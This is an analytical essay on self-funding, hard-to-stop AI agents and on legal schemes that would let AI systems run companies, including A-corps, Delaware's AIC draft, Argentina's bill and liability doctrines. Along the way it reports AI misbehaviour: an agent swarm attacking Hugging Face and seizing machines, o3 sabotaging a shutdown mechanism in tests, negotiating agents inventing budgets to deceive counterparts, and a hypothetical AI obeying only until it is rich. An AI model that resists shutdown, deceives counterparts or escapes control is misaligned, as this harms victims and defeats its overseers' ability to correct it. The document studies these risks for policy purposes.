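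Hu and Rong describe a scale of "infrastructural hardness", meaning how hard it is to intervene in the underlying systems. A program on a rented server is at the soft end, because one cloud company can stop it and a court can order the company to do so. At the hard end, unrelated owners supply the machines, the agent alone controls its keys, and nobody can change the rules or the code without wide agreement. They place Spore.fun near the hard end. On that platform, AI agents issue digital tokens to raise money and can start new agents, and Hu and Rong say that not even the developers can shut them down.

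Hardness is separate from autonomy. A very capable agent on an ordinary cloud server may make all its own decisions and still be easy to stop, while a crude program that follows fixed rules may be almost impossible to stop. A high position on the scale is therefore evidence that a system will keep running, but not that it has aims.

The scale also measures only whether one party can intervene alone. Several parties may be able to intervene together, and a system that is hard to control in one place often has other parts that are easier to control. Ooki DAO's code ran on a blockchain, but Orrick ordered its website shut because the public reached the platform through it. An agent that sells posters similarly needs somewhere to find customers.

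### Truth Terminal and its creator

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that the AI researcher Andy Ayrey started as a performance art experiment. It became famous for its provocative posts on X. Hu and Rong credit it with "independently soliciting and securing" $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Its supporters then launched a joke cryptocurrency, GOAT, whose total value briefly reached $1 billion.

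"Independently" is too strong. Ayrey has said he approved the chatbot's posts before they appeared, so he could have prevented the appeal for money. X could also have suspended the account, as Hu and Rong point out when they rank Truth Terminal well below Spore.fun for hardness. Its independence also depends on who held the keys to its wallet, because that person could have spent or withheld the money.

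Truth Terminal also did not support itself in the way that Qu and colleagues' first threshold requires. Andreessen gave it money, and other people created the coin. They may have done so largely because they enjoyed the idea of a rich chatbot, and not many agents could get income that way. Qu and colleagues say most agents of this type rely on issuing such coins and are fragile as a result.

### Whether AI agents can earn their keep

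A more ordinary test began in April 2026, when Andon Labs opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco and put an AI agent named Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the shop's human owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna hired staff, chose the stock and set prices, while human employees greeted customers and filled the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

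Luna made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large unnecessary orders. In The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a visitor found no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. The trade article *When an AI agent opens a new store* put revenue at only $2,000, though the shop had been open for just a few weeks. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. They said it could do each part of the job but might lack a sense of strategy.

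Luna is at level 1, because people supplied the money, the premises and the aim for Andon Market. The shop's website nevertheless calls Luna the "Owner" and the shop "AI-owned".

AI agents are improving quickly at paid remote work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human judges decide whether a client would accept an agent's work as at least as good as a professional's. The best system passed on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, with Opus 4.8 at 8.3 and GPT-5.5 at 6.3, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Fable 5 was scored on only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to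 the model during testing. Counting the other 22 as failures would lower its score to 14.6 per cent.

A success rate of 16 per cent would ruin the poster business, but these projects pay far more. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* values them at more than $140,000 in total, or about $580 each. If the successful projects paid the average price, an agent would earn about $94 per attempt, which could well exceed the cost of running the model. But real clients would soon stop hiring a freelancer who failed five times out of six. Freelance platforms may also demand proof of identity and ban automated accounts.

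The index gives an agent a well-defined project and somebody to judge the result. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such tests would not mean that AI could do a whole job. A self-funding agent would also have to find clients, agree terms, collect payment and avoid fraud.

Qu and colleagues cite one agent that came closer to doing this. It published more than 2,000 blog posts in a week and earned about $200. MiniMax says its M2.5 model costs a dollar an hour to run, so a week of continuous work would cost $168 and leave $32 for everything else. The earnings figure comes from a LinkedIn post by the man who built the agent, and one week is too short to show whether the income would last. Still, these figures suggest that the cheapest agents may already be near the first threshold. There is much weaker evidence that an agent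 can stay above it for months without help.

### Sovereign, rogue or both

The policy writer Dean Ball believes that such agents are coming whatever governments do. In an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, written after the Hugging Face attack, he distinguishes rogue agents, which act harmfully outside human control, from sovereign agents, which pay for their own computing and which no human can shut down. The Hugging Face attackers were rogue but not sovereign, because they never tried to copy themselves elsewhere or buy their own computing.

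An agent could also be sovereign without being rogue, for instance if it sold translations, paid its bills and broke no laws. Ball expects some sovereign agents to behave like this, but he expects others to turn to crime because competition will push the price of honest online work down to roughly the cost of running an agent. He also reports meeting people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release sovereign agents.

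Ball opposes a complete ban. He argues that if the law treats every ownerless agent as a criminal, a law-abiding one has no legal way to earn money and so has a strong reason to break the law. He compares this to how the American war on drugs made the drug trade worse.

Ball proposes a system of identification instead. Each agent would have a permanent, unique identifier. If an agent worked for a person, anyone dealing with it could trace it to that person. If an agent without a human user committed crimes, its identifier would let businesses refuse to deal with it and let others freeze its assets. Lawful agents could trade, but Ball would still bar sovereign agents from some activities, such as buying houses or operating bulldozers. He also wants people to remain free to speak anonymously.

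It is unclear what the identifier should attach to. If it belongs to a single running copy, a blacklisted agent may start another. If it belongs to a whole family of models, one copy's crimes could shut out all the others. Ball suggests that such collective punishment might encourage AI systems that do AI research to make their successors behave well. This would work only if those systems cared what happened to other copies, and nobody has established that they do.

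### Does this accept what governments should prevent?

One reader replied below Ball's essay that it was outrageous for people in AI companies to keep calling the outcome inevitable. Qu and colleagues are closer to Ball, since they think regulation will reduce the number of self-sovereign agents but not eliminate them. But they put more weight on prevention than Ball does, and suggest watching for unusual automated purchases of computing, making fully automated participation in markets more expensive, and checking in sensitive settings whether a user is human.

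Ball's own proposal partly supports the case for prevention, because he would not allow anonymous accounts with access to large amounts of computing. If cloud companies can check identities well enough to exclude a blacklisted agent, they can probably exclude most agents that have no human sponsor. A few would escape, but prevention doesn't have to be perfect to be worthwhile. In the example of the copies, raising daily removals from 8 to 12 per cent was enough to turn growth into decline.

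The comparison with drugs is also weaker than it looks. Drug dealers exist whether or not the law lets them earn an honest living, whereas an agent that can't pay for computing stops running. A ban could push some agents into crime and leave many more without the money to keep running. Letting agents earn money legally is also risky, because a successful agent can pay for more copies of itself, and Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking revenue may drift into crime when crime pays better.

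Ball's argument is stronger if many agents are already running and hosts in some countries refuse to cooperate. A complete ban would then remove lawful agents' incentive to obey the law, while a register would at least help investigators tell them apart from the others. But the case for starting with admission depends heavily on his claim that such agents are inevitable, and current agents struggle to earn enough to cover their own costs, which is a reason to try prevention first.

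### Whether paying one's own bills shows aims of one's own

The cases look quite different when the five questions are put side by side.

| | Ooki DAO | Truth Terminal | Luna | A level 4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boundary* | One name and treasury, anonymous members | One chatbot and account | One shop manager | Unclear once copies begin to differ |
| *Aims* | Chosen by token holders | Not tested | Profit, chosen by the founders | Chosen by a developer who may have gone |
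| *Resources* | Customers' fees | Gifts and a coin made by supporters | The founders' $100,000 | Its own earnings |
| *Continuance* | Outlived its founding company's control | Depended on Ayrey and X | Depends on the founders | No single party can end it |
| *Response to sanctions* | Discussed the lawsuit but did not appear | Not tested | Not tested | Depends on what it is trying to do |

Self-funding answers the question about resources and helps with the one about continuance, but it does much less to answer the question about aims. Qu and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that pursue a goal their developer chose, such as earning revenue or surviving, and never rewrite it. Permanent capital kept the Dutch East India Company going after its first investors had sold their shares. Similarly, a self-funding agent might earn money for years after its developer died and still be following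 its original instructions.

An AI system may want to stay in operation only as a means to an end that somebody else set, so this isn't decisive either. Ball points out that almost any capable agent with a long task has a reason to protect its money and its access to computing, because it cannot finish the task without them.

An evaluator could look for an agent's final goal by making the steps toward it unnecessary, as Kenton and colleagues did with the mouse and the cheese. Suppose the poster agent receives free computing indefinitely. It should stop selling posters if it was earning money only to keep running, and carry on if its developer told it to make money. If it begins spending its savings on something that neither survival nor its instructions can explain, and does so again in other settings, the evaluator has some evidence of an aim that nobody gave it.

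A bank that the agent is trying to defraud has to predict the agent's next move right away. Because the developer no longer gives orders, the bank will predict better by asking what would bring the agent money than by asking what the developer wants today. For the bank's purposes, the agent is an independent principal even if its aim came from the developer. A court would have more reason to care where the aim came from, because the developer who chose it may still be alive and able to pay.

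## Proposals to let AI systems act through their own companies

People harmed by an ownerless AI agent need a defendant with money, even if a bank can predict the agent's next move without knowing who is responsible for it. Several lawyers and governments have proposed giving AI systems companies to act through, so that victims can sue the company and collect damages from its funds. Nearly all of these proposals keep a human owner somewhere, but they differ in how much the owner has to do and how much the owner can lose.

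### From electronic persons to companies without members

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, as a long-term option, giving the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. Other options included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI and law signed an open letter against the new status, arguing among other things that it overestimated what robots could do. The Commission never proposed it, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems have no legal personality. Even with the new status, a robot with no money couldn't have paid for damage, so compensation would have had to come from the insurance or the fund.

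Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2014 and 2015 that software might not need a new legal status. He relied on the limited liability company, or LLC, an American type of company whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules. Under his proposal, someone forms an LLC and signs an agreement that the company will act on a particular program's output and will continue to exist without members. The founder then resigns. This leaves the program, which is still not a legal person, in control of a company that is a legal person and has no human owner.

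The founder's resignation is the doubtful step, because LLC laws commonly dissolve a company that has no members. Bayern has to treat this rule as a default that the founder's agreement can override, and critics doubt that courts would accept that.

It may be easier to put an AI system in charge while a human stays on as owner. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) cites a 2023 paper in *Science* arguing that the law in several states does not clearly prevent this. But Delaware requires the directors of an ordinary corporation to be human. Its Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has also said, according to *Government Technology*, that AI probably could not start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the process.

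### How an A-corp would work

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. A person creates one by entering it in a public register and disclosing that they own it. A sale takes effect only when the register records it. The A-corp can hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. Its owner has limited liability, though a court could still hold the owner personally liable for fraud or for underfunding the company.

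The owner then gives an AI manager a secret digital key, and whatever the manager signs with it counts as the company's act. The manager can issue narrower permissions, called tokens, to other AI systems. One token might let a system inspect a home network's settings but not change them, and another might let a system spend up to $100. Before a shop accepts an order, its software checks the signature and the spending limit against the register, much as a web browser checks a site's certificate.

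The shop doesn't have to work out whether the same system signed today and yesterday. The company also can't avoid liability by arguing that a subordinate exceeded its role, because the law recognises only the A-corp, not the systems inside it. This is stricter than the rule in *New York Central*, which made the railroad liable only for what employees did within the scope of their jobs.

On Arbel and colleagues' account, an A-corp has legally acted only if its certificate is attached to the act. But an AI system that guesses the password of a neighbour's router never has to show anyone a credential. They would make registration compulsory for AI agents that act in public and require businesses to check credentials. That would help with sales and loans, but a court would still need something like the railroad rule to attribute an unsigned trespass to the company.

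The A-corp also owns the funds and computing that its AI systems need to do anything. If the systems cause harm, a court takes the damages out of those funds. Arbel and colleagues expect this to give the AI systems themselves a reason to obey the law.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp to deal with two problems of identification, which they illustrate with a story set in 2030. A man taps "Yes" when his AI assistant offers to speed up his internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, queries another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents tell him that his house has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and the decision is logged under a version of the assistant that nobody claims.

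"Thin" identity connects an act to the human behind it. It resembles the rules that require banks to identify their customers. An A-corp provides it directly, since every signed act can be traced through a company to its registered owner.

"Thick" identity refers to the AI agent itself, whichever collection of models and copies pursues a stable set of goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need this concept because human owners often can't foresee or prevent what their agents do. They compare the problem to a murder by a Wal-Mart employee. Fining Wal-Mart may encourage better supervision, but the law also punishes the employee because he knows his own plans and can prevent the murder simply by not committing it.

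A penalty has to reach whoever has the goal. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a court that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins are equally happy when either succeeds, Anna will confess to everything while Betty carries on. The court should treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Some agents in the swarm that attacked Hugging Face behaved a little like Anna in the second case. After losing their own score, they volunteered for experiments that might help the rest.

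It is hard to say what an AI system would count as itself. In Palisade Research tests cited by Arbel and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more when they were told that the machine held their only copy. For those models, shutting down one copy may matter less if others survive. The tests can't show whether the models would make sacrifices for those other copies.

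A-corps would avoid this question by letting AI systems sort themselves into groups that each control a fund of money. Suppose one copy of a model is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another is told to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy holds the key to the company's money. If it shares the key, the other copy may buy a ticket to Copenhagen, so it only lets the other copy compare taxi prices. Arbel and colleagues expect managers like the Istanbul copy to give broad powers only to systems that share their goals. Managers that choose badly will run out of money. The remaining companies should each behave like a single agent with consistent goals, and avoid causing harm because paying damages would set back those goals.

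### Would scarce money make A-corps obey the law?

The argument depends on AI managers having lasting goals that money can serve, but the evidence for this is weak. Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote no better when success would fund an outcome they had ranked highly. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which models adjust their behaviour as legal penalties change. This supports the claim that models take account of penalties they know about, but a good instrument told to maximise profit would do the same. If the manager only carries out its owner's wishes, a fine works by changing the owner's mind, as it would have with Salomon. The A-corp would still provide thin identity, but there would be no separate AI agent to deter.

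An AI manager with its own goals must also be able to spend the company's money on them. But the profits belong to the owner, who has no obvious reason to fund the AI's goals. Arbel and colleagues concede that the owner might take the money out and close the company. They suggest that owners of successful A-corps could pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it spend some of the funds as it likes. Without such an arrangement, the AI loses access to computing when a court takes the company's money, but it loses no money it could openly have spent on itself. This is the weakest part of the argument, and it hasn't been tested in any existing company.

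Another premise is that AI systems can't easily get resources without a company. The Hugging Face attackers had no company, yet they took over outside machines. Compulsory registration would stop honest hosts from selling computing power to unregistered agents, but it would not stop those agents from stealing it.

The expected penalty also has to exceed the gain, and limited liability can prevent this. Suppose an A-corp with $20,000 can advance its goal by $10,000 through a fraud that costs the victims $100,000, and has a 30 per cent chance of being caught. If it had to pay the full $100,000, its expected loss would be $30,000 and it would not commit the fraud. But it can lose only $20,000, so its expected loss is $6,000 and the fraud is worthwhile. Liability would deter the company only if it held more than about $33,000. Even a rich A-corp might take the risk if one last transaction would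 achieve its goal, because it would have no further use for the money.

Finally, failure has to remove bad arrangements, not just bad companies. If an owner replaces a bankrupt A-corp with another that uses the same model and instructions, nothing has improved. Badly organised companies can also survive for a long time, as the East India Company did for a century after its rescue in 1773.

A well-organised A-corp's consistent goals would make it easier to predict, but it might still commit any crime that was profitable. Arbel and colleagues' argument is most plausible for a company that has a lot to lose, whose manager shares in the profits and whose wrongdoing is usually discovered.

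### Delaware's supervised trial

Several American states have banned AI personhood, but Delaware is considering a type of company that an AI system would manage. Delaware has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). Its legislature asked the state's AI commission to design a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials waive some rules for participants. The resulting draft, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026 and would create this type of company, called an artificial intelligence company (AIC).

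An AIC would have exactly one owner and an AI manager. The owner would have to name a human representative. If the AI manager dropped out, the owner would have to run the business itself until it appointed another. The owner could see every record and close the company at any time. An AIC left without an owner would be dissolved, which rules out Bayern's method. Participants would have to swear that they could shut the agent down, and the Secretary of State could order an AIC closed if it broke the rules.

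In the trial, only organisations could apply, so another company, not a person, would own each AIC. The public certificate would name that company but not the people behind it, so it would provide weaker thin identity than an A-corp's register. Read literally, the draft also lets AICs deal only with other organisations during the trial, so a shop that sold candles to passers-by, like Andon Market, could not take part.

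The draft relies more on capital than on insurance. An AIC's assets would have to exceed its debts by a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and it would have to hold at least that amount in cash or near-cash assets. If the company fell short, the owner would have to add money, and creditors could enforce that duty. The AIC could buy liability insurance to protect itself or its owner, but would not have to.

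If the AIC had enough capital when it did something wrong, nobody could make its owner pay merely by arguing that the company was the owner's instrument or agent. Delaware would allow that argument if the company was underfunded. The trial judge in *Salomon* relied on much the same argument. The owner would also be liable for using the AIC to commit fraud or deliberately break the law, or for letting it do business that the owner should have known was outside its stated purpose.

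The draft presumes that an AI agent intended its acts and any consequences that a sensible person would have foreseen. It also presumes that the agent and the company know whatever the agent can derive from its training. For a model trained on much of the internet, that could be far more than the combined knowledge of all the tellers at the Bank of New England. These presumptions let a court avoid examining the machine's state of mind, but they are not evidence that it has aims of its own. The draft defines an AI agent as a system that carries out "specific, predetermined goals", and in this respect an AIC resembles Salomon's company.

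Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, the chief executive of the AI company Norm Ai, argued for the plan in Fortune (2026). They said that a legal identity makes an AI system's conduct traceable and gives victims a definite party to claim against. Stan points out that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the trial and that Nay's firm is helping to build it. A claim is also useful only if the AI system's company has enough money to pay it, which depends on a figure that Patibanda-Sanchez's own office would choose.

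The manager would have to record everything it did, which could help a victim prove what the owner knew. The Innovation Attorney, a lawyer's newsletter, asks whether these records might destroy the owner's protection. It also asks whether the more than $2 billion a year Delaware earns from companies will lead it to make AICs permanent before courts have tested them. As drafted, each test could last 24 months, and the Act would expire after 36 months unless the legislature extended it. The public might learn little in the meantime, because the draft exempts many of the trial's records from the state's freedom of information law.

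On 19 November 2026, Quinn reported that nobody had yet introduced the draft in the legislature, where it would need three fifths of the members of each house. In October, James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, had asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* (Cawley, 2026) seems to concern the same measure, although under the draft the owner, not the AI, sets up the company.

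### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

President Javier Milei of Argentina has promoted AI-run companies as a way to attract business. Jaureguy's *Milei permitirá que "corporaciones no humanas" sean dirigidas por IA* (2026) describes a *Financial Times* article in which Milei proposed to deregulate AI, cut taxes and let machines manage companies. Milei sent the Senate a draft law in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026).

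*Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would still require each company to have a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. Victims could therefore pursue the promoter's own property, which would give the promoter a strong reason to supervise the AI or buy insurance. This is more demanding than Delaware's draft, but only if the promoter has property worth pursuing.

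Milei has described the plan differently abroad. El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (2026) reports that in September he promised AI companies "limited liability" in speeches at the United Nations and to business groups in New York. Both descriptions could be accurate if the law protected investors from liability but not the promoter. Experts quoted under the same headline in ABC Color (2026) called the bill a leap into the void that would make Argentina a laboratory for impunity. The bill had not become law by late September.

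### Whether criminals would benefit most

Lynn LoPucki, an American law professor, argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that companies controlled by software would prosper mainly in crime and terrorism. Honest businesses can already use human managers, so they would gain less from software control than criminal businesses, which would get a manager that nobody can imprison. The software could also trade under the company's name, and other people might not realise that no human was in charge. LoPucki thought governments would struggle to prevent this, because they often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to another jurisdiction to avoid a government's rules. He concluded that the law should ban such companies.

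Arbel and colleagues reply that an A-corp would remove the anonymity that makes companies useful to criminals. To deal with companies that move abroad, they would make registration a condition of access to American customers and computing. This is a good answer to hidden control if the register is accurate. But it is easy to find people to lend their names, as Salomon did with his relatives, and a fraudster could pay a homeless man to be the registered owner. Officials would have to check who really controlled the company, which LoPucki doubted they could do.

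Governments are already competing in roughly the way LoPucki feared. Delaware News reports that state senator Stephanie Hansen welcomed Delaware's trial for "putting Delaware ahead of other states". Milei hopes to attract companies by regulating less. But a ban would be hard to enforce, because a criminal can already set up an ordinary LLC, name himself as manager and let software make every decision.

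### One defect in a thousand companies

Even an honest AI-run company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analyses this problem in a 2026 paper (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). AI companies would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could divide a business among many of them, each with very little capital. Many of these companies would also run on the same model, so a single defect could cause harm in all of them at once.

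Suppose 1,000 AI-run bookkeeping companies each hold $10,000. When one makes a serious mistake, its clients lose $100,000 and recover at most $10,000. The table compares two ways such mistakes might happen. In the first, each company independently has a 1 per cent chance of making one each year. In the second, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a defect in the shared model causes all 1,000 to make one together.

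| | Separate faults | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Harm in a typical year | About $1 million | Nothing |
| Harm in the worst year of a hundred | About $1.8 million | $100 million |
| The companies' combined capital | $10 million | $10 million |

If the faults are separate, insurance solves most of the problem. Each company pays a little over $1,000 a year, and an insurer with $2 million available can pay every claim in more than 99.5 per cent of years. If the companies share a defect, the average cost is the same, but the insurer needs $100 million in a single year. Without insurance, the companies lose their $10 million and the clients bear the other $90 million.

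The shared defect also weakens the incentive to prevent the harm. Suppose the model's developer could remove the defect by spending $300,000 a year on testing. The testing would be worthwhile because it would prevent an average of $1 million in harm a year. But the companies' own expected loss is only 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000 a year, so they would not pay for it. If the developer had to bear 5 per cent of the clients' unpaid losses, its expected cost would be $45,000 a year, which is also too little to justify the testing. Zucca chose 5 per cent for comparison because securitisation rules require sellers of bundled loans to keep at least that share of the risk.

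The developer would pay for the $300,000 of testing only if it bore at least a third of the unpaid losses. If the testing cost $850,000, it would still be worth doing, but the developer would need to bear about 94 per cent of those losses before it would pay. Zucca therefore concludes that developers should bear nearly all of the losses that the companies using their models can't pay.

Ordinary capital rules may not help. Insurance regulation often requires a firm to hold enough money to survive all but the worst 0.5 per cent of years. If the defect would cause harm only once in 250 years, the rule would require no capital for it. A developer whose testing reduced the risk to once in 1,000 years would therefore gain nothing under the rule, even though it had cut the expected harm by three quarters.

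Zucca would let victims claim against all the companies under common control. If one person owned 100 of the bookkeeping companies, a client could claim against their combined $1 million. That would easily cover an isolated mistake, but not the shared defect, which would cause $10 million of harm across those 100 companies. Zucca would therefore also make developers liable for defects in their models and require them to hold capital to pay claims.

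Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage owners from creating too many. Delaware's proposed annual tax of $1,000 per company would discourage anyone from dividing a business into companies worth $10,000, but it would not stop thousands of unrelated owners from choosing the same popular model. Delaware's draft contains no special liability for model developers, and its capital rules apply to each AIC separately. A defect in a shared model becomes much more dangerous when many companies depend on it, so a trial with a few companies would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

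### Whether wealth would pass out of human hands

If A-corps succeed, AI managers could control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps and pay the money to people who lose their jobs or to everyone. Voters could also keep AI systems out of critical industries, or limit an A-corp's size according to its record.

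These replies are reasonable while humans own the companies and can take the profits. An A-corp with a human owner keeps its wealth in human ownership, unlike Bayern's company without members. But owners can lose control without losing their shares. The East India Company's shareholders in London received dividends while officers in Bengal decided whom to fight. If AI managers were much better at business than their owners, an owner who overruled them would lose money to competitors who didn't. Owners might soon have little practical choice but to approve whatever their managers proposed.

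Taxes and size limits also depend on governments being willing to impose them. A rich A-corp could lobby against them, as the East India Company did. It might do so for its owner, or for its AI manager if the manager's goals had come to differ from the owner's.

Another worry is that an AI system might behave well until it had enough money to stop obeying. Arbel and colleagues argue that A-corps would make this less dangerous, because the money would sit in registered accounts that a court could seize. They also expect other A-corps to help resist one that turned against the orderly economy they profit from. Zucca's analysis gives a reason to doubt that they would help, since many of them might be running on the same model.

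## Laws and doctrines that keep a human answerable

A-corps and Delaware's AI-run companies are meant to give people harmed by AI somebody to sue. Many lawyers think a court can already make the person or company that used the system pay, because that party chose to use it and usually profits from it. On this view, the law can govern very capable AI while still treating it as an instrument, and any other approach would help the people responsible avoid liability.

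### Programs as instrumentalities

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, only a person can be a principal or an agent. A person is anything with the legal capacity to hold rights and owe duties, which includes a company but not software. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* quotes the official comment that a program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". Programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", as dogs and inanimate objects can be. If a program malfunctions unexpectedly, its user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty tool.

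Treating a program as an instrument can expose its user to less liability than treating it as an agent. When a delivery driver on the job carelessly hits a cyclist, the employer has to pay even if it chose and supervised the driver well. When a delivery robot hits a cyclist, the cyclist may have to prove that somebody was careless or that the robot was defective. The rule ensures that the defendant will be a person or a company, but the cyclist can still lose the case.

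The comment describes programs as they are "at present", and Powell thinks the rule should now change. The *Restatement* relied on an article arguing that programs have no will or interests of their own, owe no duties and cannot be defendants. Powell replies that this is true of automated systems, which follow a script in a predictable setting, but that courts should recognise autonomous systems as persons because they can handle events their makers did not foresee. The article's points about duties and defendants are circular, since they hold only because the law has not made programs persons. Its points about will and interests are harder to dismiss, because the evidence that current models have stable aims of their own is still weak.

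### Companies that disown their software

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for what its website chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, was told by the chatbot that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, contrary to the policy on another page of the site. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

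*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the decision as authority that companies are responsible for the automated agents they deploy. The case was an easy one, though, because the chatbot was on the airline's own website and was giving a customer information about the airline's own fares.

A fourteen-year-old boy killed himself after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes the company's two arguments for dismissal. The company argued that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words, and that the chatbot was a service, so the law on defective products did not apply. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Florida accepted neither argument. Her ruling only let the case proceed, and it concerned a chatbot's conversation,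 not an agent that had spent money or signed a contract.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance software, and the driver responsible for the rest. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) cites the case as an example of how courts treat autonomous machines as objects that cannot bear responsibility.

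California is testing the same approach on a much larger scale. Blycha and colleagues report that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Because the case concerns OpenAI's conduct, the state does not need to establish the agents' intent.

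Stanger and Schneier point out that companies can be inconsistent about whether an AI system's output is their own conduct. In 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI told a court in Colorado that the output of its chatbot Grok was protected speech. The previous summer, after Grok praised Hitler, xAI had blamed a change to separate code and issued an apology in Grok's name. If Grok were a legal person, xAI could more easily claim the benefits of Grok's speech and disown the harm.

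### Intent without a person

The tribunal in *Moffatt* did not have to consider the chatbot's state of mind, because a careless statement was enough for liability. But fraud and many crimes require intent. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without making the system a person, because legal intent has never been only a description of someone's mental state.

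The main example from contract law is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954). Zehmer signed a paper selling his farm and later said he had been joking. A Virginia court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had looked serious to the buyer. American statutes on electronic contracts similarly bind a company to a deal its software makes, even if no human reviewed it. The company supplies the necessary intent when it decides to use the software for transactions.

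Gervais and Nay divide the problem into three layers. Status concerns whether something is a legal person with rights. Attribution concerns whether the law treats conduct as intentional, and whose conduct it is. Governance covers ways to manage risk, such as regulation and insurance. Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent invents a budget limit to get a lower price. The agent has no legal status, so the seller cannot sue it. A court can still attribute the lie to the company, and a regulator can require companies that use such agents to keep logs or carry insurance.

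In one of Gervais and Nay's experiments, pairs of AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and invented budgets and cost pressures that their instructions did not mention. In the other, an agent had to build a piece of server software while the researchers broke things around it. In 50 trials it sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. Gervais and Nay compare this to the persistence from which courts infer a human defendant's purpose. The comparison works for attribution, but the researchers set the goal, and a good instrument would stick to it too. An AI coding tool designed, ran and provisionally assessed the experiments with little human steering, so the results need independent checking.

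One proposal uses five factors to decide when to treat AI conduct as intentional: how much the system acts on its own initiative, whether it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its designers encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. These factors give mixed results when applied to the attack on Hugging Face.

| Factor | In the Hugging Face attack | Support for treating it as intentional |
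|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | Agents chose the target and the methods | Strong |
| Goal persistence | Agents worked for days on tasks that looked impossible | Strong |
| Inducement of reliance | Hugging Face never dealt with the agents or trusted them | None |
| Opacity | Investigators had the agents' written reasoning but could not be sure of their motives | Moderate |
| Deployment context | OpenAI was testing hacking skills with reduced safeguards | Strong |

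On these factors, a civil court could reasonably treat the break-in as deliberate and attribute it to OpenAI, although nobody there wanted it. Criminal liability would be harder to establish. Gervais and Nay reject the idea of a guilty machine, so a prosecutor would have to find a person who knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Some staff had seen warning signs, but the leaders who let the tests restart did not know about the message board. The rule in *New York Central* would not help the prosecutor, because it attributes a human employee's intent to the company. Gervais and Nay accept that criminal law should be a last resort here, and suggest new offences for people who knowingly expose others to serious danger by deploying AI.

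The factors have no weights and no threshold, so two judges could apply them to the same facts and disagree. They also mix evidence about the system with reasons for holding somebody liable. For example, a medical program could be used in a dangerous setting and be impossible to explain, yet have no aims. A security team should therefore look mainly at the first two factors when it asks whether a system has aims, and should still check where those aims came from.

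### What the state bans forbid

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) counts at least four American states with laws that explicitly prohibit AI personhood. The table compares three of those laws with a bill proposed in Kentucky.

| Measure | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
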